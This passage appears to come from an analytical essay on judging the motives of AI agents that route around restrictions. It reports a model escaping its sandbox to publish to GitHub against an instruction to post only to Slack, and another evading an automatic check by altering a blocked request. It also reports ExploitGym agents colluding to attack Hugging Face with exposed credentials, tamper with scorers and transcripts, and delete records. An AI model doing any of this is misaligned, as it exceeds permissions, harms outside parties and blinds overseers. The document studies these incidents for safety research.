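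The source of the belief also matters. In four earlier incidents that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models attacked real systems after being falsely told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A model that repeats what it was told in its instructions has a better excuse than one that reaches the same conclusion through its own poor reasoning.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This is sensible, since otherwise any model could excuse its behaviour by writing that nothing was real. But it leaves open whether the model knew, in the ordinary sense, that it was harming someone. It may have been in a state somewhere between lying and being mistaken, like a person who talks himself into believing that a wallet on the pavement has no owner.

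An OpenAI model did something very similar. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report on incidents the company disclosed in October 2026, describes how the model found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. In its reasoning, the model asked whether it had permission, then argued that the details were public, that someone might steal the money anyway, and that the owner had presumably abandoned the wallet. It raised the ethical question again after paying. Whether or not its answers were sound, the model had clearly noticed that someone might object.

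The same report describes an agent that knew web access was forbidden and used outside services to get round the restriction. It kept developing this method after it had found another way to answer, and even after the task was over. Neither ignorance of the rule nor the lack of another route explains what it did.

A model's written reasons are less reliable evidence of its motive. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose files revealed that its main client used the product to watch an ethnic minority. The model sometimes added a warning to the investors and gave many reasons for it at once. Removing the ethical content from the files cut the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%, by far the largest effect of any single change, yet ethics was not the reason the model cited most often.

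They also found that the model behaved almost identically whether or not it had remarked that it might be in a test. Mythos 5's remarks about simulated targets may likewise have had little effect on what it did. Changing the circumstances and watching how the agent behaves is a better way to find its motive than reading its own account.

A judge needs less evidence to establish that the agent knew what the user wanted. If the shipping agent writes that the user doesn't want it to fake the results and then special-cases the parcels, it knew the user's wishes, whatever led it to ignore them. The remark has to come before the exploit, since an agent may notice a problem only afterwards. It also has to be about what the user wants. A note that the code may not work for other parcels shows only that the agent saw a technical weakness. Many of the agents in *BAITBENCH* expressed their awareness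 this way.

The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence. Suppose agents that know the user would object write this down beforehand in 30% of runs, and agents that don't know write something similar in 2%. Finding the remark multiplies the odds that the agent knew by 15. Not finding it multiplies them by 70/98, or about 0.71, so a judge who started with even odds would still put the chance that the agent knew at about 42%.

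## Two incidents of 2026 judged by these tests

Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how these tests work outside an experiment. In one, a model spent an hour getting past a restriction so that it could publish a result. In the other, hundreds of agents kept cheating for days after they had found the answers to their tasks. Nobody set up either incident to study rerouting, and outsiders can't rerun them, so anyone judging them has to rely on what OpenAI and a few visiting researchers published.

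### An hour spent on one submission

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit their results publicly on GitHub.

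The model was working in a sandbox, an environment that blocks outside access. After about an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and made the submission. Earlier models had found no way out and had given up on submitting. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later records cite it.

The model therefore faced both a prohibition and a barrier. "Only to Slack" rules out GitHub, and a sandbox's purpose is much clearer than a locked file's. But the model had written instructions to do exactly what the sandbox blocked, so it could have taken the block for an oversight.

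The ranked-list explanation fits this incident well. The submission was a step in the contest's instructions, so the model didn't have to think of it. According to OpenAI, previous models would stop at a restriction like this and return to the user, while this one often kept trying. Trying something else may have been the next option on this model's list, as telling the user was for earlier models. It could have kept going for an hour because it repeatedly overestimated its chances of success.

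However, the sandbox blocked every ordinary way of submitting, so a model working through a list of them would have failed each time. This model succeeded by looking for a weakness in the sandbox itself, which suggests that it understood what was stopping it. It could also have reported its results in seconds with a Slack message, which was what the user wanted. The hour it spent on the GitHub submission makes more sense if its goal was the submission itself.

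The goal explanation seems slightly better, but a lot depends on what the model did during that hour, which OpenAI doesn't describe. If it repeated blocked submissions for fifty minutes and then stumbled on the weakness, it was probably searching without much of a plan. If it turned to the sandbox straight away, it was probably replanning. Comparing it with earlier models doesn't settle this. OpenAI says those models were less persistent and also unable to find a weakness, so the new model may have been more skilled but no more determined.

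Even if the model was pursuing a goal, the contest's instructions had supplied it, so we need not suppose a hidden aim. It is less clear whether the model knew the user would object. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. It doesn't say that this model had forgotten the Slack instruction, but forgetting is a plausible innocent explanation. OpenAI could test this by repeating the instruction just after the sandbox first blocks the model and seeing how many reruns stop.

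| Test | Answer | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Next in line? | Probably, since this model often kept trying | How many reruns would keep trying from the same point |
| Responsive to the reason for failure? | Probably, since it looked for a weakness in the sandbox | What it tried first, and for how long |
| Dissimilar? | Yes, but the sandbox left no similar route open | What its other attempts were like |
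| Costly? | An hour, against seconds for a Slack message | Whether an hour costs this model anything |
| Disfavoured? | The user had ruled it out, but the contest asked for it | Whether the model still had the user's instruction in mind |

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this account. The company published it to explain why it had paused the model and then restored access, so it had a reason to present the problem as solved. But admitting that a model escaped a sandbox is embarrassing, so the basic facts are probably right. OpenAI replayed some of the incidents to test its new monitoring system, not the model's motives. It warns that a replay may not repeat the original behaviour, partly because it could not reconstruct the environments perfectly.

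In a companion case, an automatic check stopped the same model from trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model retried in an altered form. The second attempt closely resembled the first, as we would expect when a narrow check leaves a similar route open, so a judge who looked only for dissimilar routes would miss why it is suspicious. The model wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was making the change to get round the check. This shows that it was using the reason for the failure and knew it was evading a safeguard. Telling the user is evidence against an intention to deceive the user, but the evasion was still deliberate.

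### Agents that already had an answer

The second incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later went to OpenAI to study what the agents had done.

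OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

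Most of the agents probably had no honest way to pass. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the given flaw can't be used to get the flag in 30% to 40% of the tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

The agents took less than four hours to develop a way to cheat that produced the correct flag for any task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full investigation. One agent confirmed the method against a real flag.

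They then kept working for days because they believed the correct flag wouldn't be enough. Their instructions warned that they would fail if they used anything except the intended flaw. They had also concluded from the benchmark's paper that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't, so any of them could have submitted the flag and passed.

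Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent had to predict what the scorer would do. It couldn't try the flag first and look for something better if the scorer rejected it. The agents were therefore responding to a failure that had never happened.

A plain list solver that checked only whether the flag was correct would have stopped once it had the flag, within four hours. The download script, for example, stops once it has the file from site 2, without checking whether the user will object to that source. The agents went on because their criterion for success included the scorer's verdict, which is much closer to representing an outcome.

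A defender of the ranked-list explanation could reply that the predicted verdict was part of the check. The agents' persistence is then easy to explain. Suppose an agent thinks the scorer will accept its flag with probability q. It could first work on a project that costs c and has a probability p of making acceptance certain. If a pass is worth R, submitting the flag straight away is worth qR on average. A successful project raises this to R, and an unsuccessful one leaves it at qR, so the project is worth doing when

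p(1 − q)R > c

Let R be 400 minutes of work and p be 5%. An agent that thinks its flag has a 95% chance of being accepted should spend at most one minute on the project, while an agent that thinks the chance is 10% should spend up to 18 minutes. If the agents lose nothing by working, both should continue.

One agent did a rough calculation of this kind when it was about to submit its answer with an untested trick for interfering with the scorer. It reasoned that a strict scorer would reject the trick and that the flag it already had was probably correct. It estimated that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and might have a more than 20% chance of ruining the submission. It therefore dropped the trick, which an agent following a fixed order would have had no reason to do.

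### Habits from training and plans for the scorer

The best evidence for a ranked list comes from the months before the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces several of the agents' methods back to May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run couldn't open the online files it needed, so it tried to reach the internet by breaking into an internal service. Four days later, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. The next day, a third agent looked for that file on Hugging Face, using a login credential that someone had left exposed online.

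OpenAI had trained the main model in the July incident while agents could communicate and get online in these ways. It also found that agents probed evaluation code and hidden files increasingly often during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training reinforced the behaviour. So by July, messaging other agents and searching Hugging Face with exposed credentials may already have been among the first things the model would try when stuck.

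Most of the 700 agents didn't need to work out how to attack Hugging Face, because others had found a way in and posted it. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined it. For an agent reading those messages, the obvious next step was to do what the others were doing. The agents were also mostly copies of one model reading the same posts, so their joining is much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be.

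The agents' work on the scorer fits the goal explanation better. They believed that seeing the correct flag earlier in a run was enough to disqualify them, so they warned newcomers not to look at theirs. The warning makes sense only given that belief about the scorer.

The same belief also ruled out some routes but not others. Replacing the target software with an easier version could make a later capture of the flag look legitimate, but it couldn't hide that the agent had already seen the flag. Tampering with the scoring or altering past records could solve both problems. An agent that coordinated much of the work had already seen its own flag, and it took a particular interest in altering transcripts. The test for skipping doomed routes is meant to detect this kind of choice.

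Some agents did try routes they expected to fail. They deleted records of their own actions after noting that the scorer probably used a different copy. But deleting a file takes almost no work, so this is only weak evidence against planning.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to explain as a plan. Agents often had no clear idea how it would help them and only hoped to find something useful. The coordinator hoped, more specifically, that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software in the agents' tasks, and it assigned other agents to look for a link. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest, though its transcript ends soon afterwards. The goal explanation therefore seems better for the work on the scorer, and the ranked-list explanation for most of the agents that joined the attack.

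In both incidents, the agents as a group used very different methods, but any single agent might have worked on only one or two of them. The variety therefore doesn't show how far any one agent moved from its first route, which limits it as evidence that the agents were pursuing a goal.

### What the agents gave up and what they knew

Days of work may have been no sacrifice for the agents, since they had large budgets. Some, however, volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might teach the others something about the scorer. One agent agreed to end its run early after others pressed it, even though it had a very large budget left.

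That agent acted as if the information were worth more than its chance of passing. But it wrote that its prospects might be close to zero, so it may have thought it was giving up very little. If it believed that, it was wrong, because it could have passed by submitting the flag.

Neither explanation, in its simplest form, accounts for these sacrifices. Neither a list of ways to pass one's own task nor a plan to pass it would include ruining that task. The agents may have adopted a shared goal of finding a method that worked for everyone. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to work together in some settings.

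The evidence of what these agents knew is better than in the Slack case. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues often found remarks like these, and they found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the task. The sample is too small to show how many of the 700 agents knew the attack was out of scope before they joined.

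At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email a researcher asking for access to data, because it would be social engineering. The agents could recognise limits and sometimes acted on them, but this rarely kept them out of the attack. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

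These findings contradict some of the early coverage. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI hadn't known it was hacking and was only completing a task. The article also quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent wasn't trying to break things. He may well be right, because an agent can know it is trespassing without wanting to do damage.

The table judges the work on the scorer and the attack separately.

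| Test | Work on the scorer | Joining the attack | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next in line? | Partly, since agents had probed evaluation code in training | For most agents, since others had posted a way in | How the model ranked these routes beforehand |
| Responsive to the reason for failure? | Yes, though the agents had only predicted the failure | Weakly, since many had no clear plan | What they would have done after a real rejection |
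| Dissimilar? | Yes, across the group | Yes, compared with the work on the scorer | How many different routes each agent tried |
| Costly? | Days of work and, for some agents, their own tasks | Little, once a way in existed | What counts as a cost to these agents |
| Disfavoured? | Yes, since the instructions allowed only the intended flaw | Yes, and agents often wrote that it was out of scope | How many knew this before they acted |

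### The dispute over motive

OpenAI calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, while the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer. The difference in motive matters because looking for solutions in one more place is ordinary search, like trying the next item on a list, whereas studying the scorer is a response to an expected rejection.

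Wijk and colleagues base their conclusion on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The two motives overlap, since an agent might read the records to find out how the scorer works. OpenAI acknowledges that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases their beliefs about the scorer kept them working on the attack. Its account therefore largely supports Wijk and colleagues. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that an edit to another account of the motive replaced its stronger wording about answer keys.

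However, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, produced the motive counts, and the researchers didn't have time to check them in detail. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to the model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to some code as a routine one. They worried that it might also make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were, which would favour the goal explanation, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

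At least 96 of the transcripts contained results the agents had falsified, although the researchers found only small and obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, could remove any non-public information from the report, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted free computing credits but no payment. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

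OpenAI's accounts are weaker evidence because the company is reporting on itself, but they include facts that reflect badly on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses the technical report to show that the company missed several warnings. On 27 June, for example, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI had little reason to invent such details, so its timeline is probably more reliable than its explanation of the agents' motives.

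Resampling could help settle the dispute, but OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers. A large share of the agents also stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, so many probably never got to submit an answer.

OpenAI could still run a test with GPT-5.6 Sol by restoring transcripts from agents that had just obtained the correct flag and adding a message that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that had carried on because they expected a rejection should then submit their answers and stop. If agents kept probing the scorer, their behavior would need another explanation, such as a habit learned in training. The result might not apply to the research model, which did most of the work in July.
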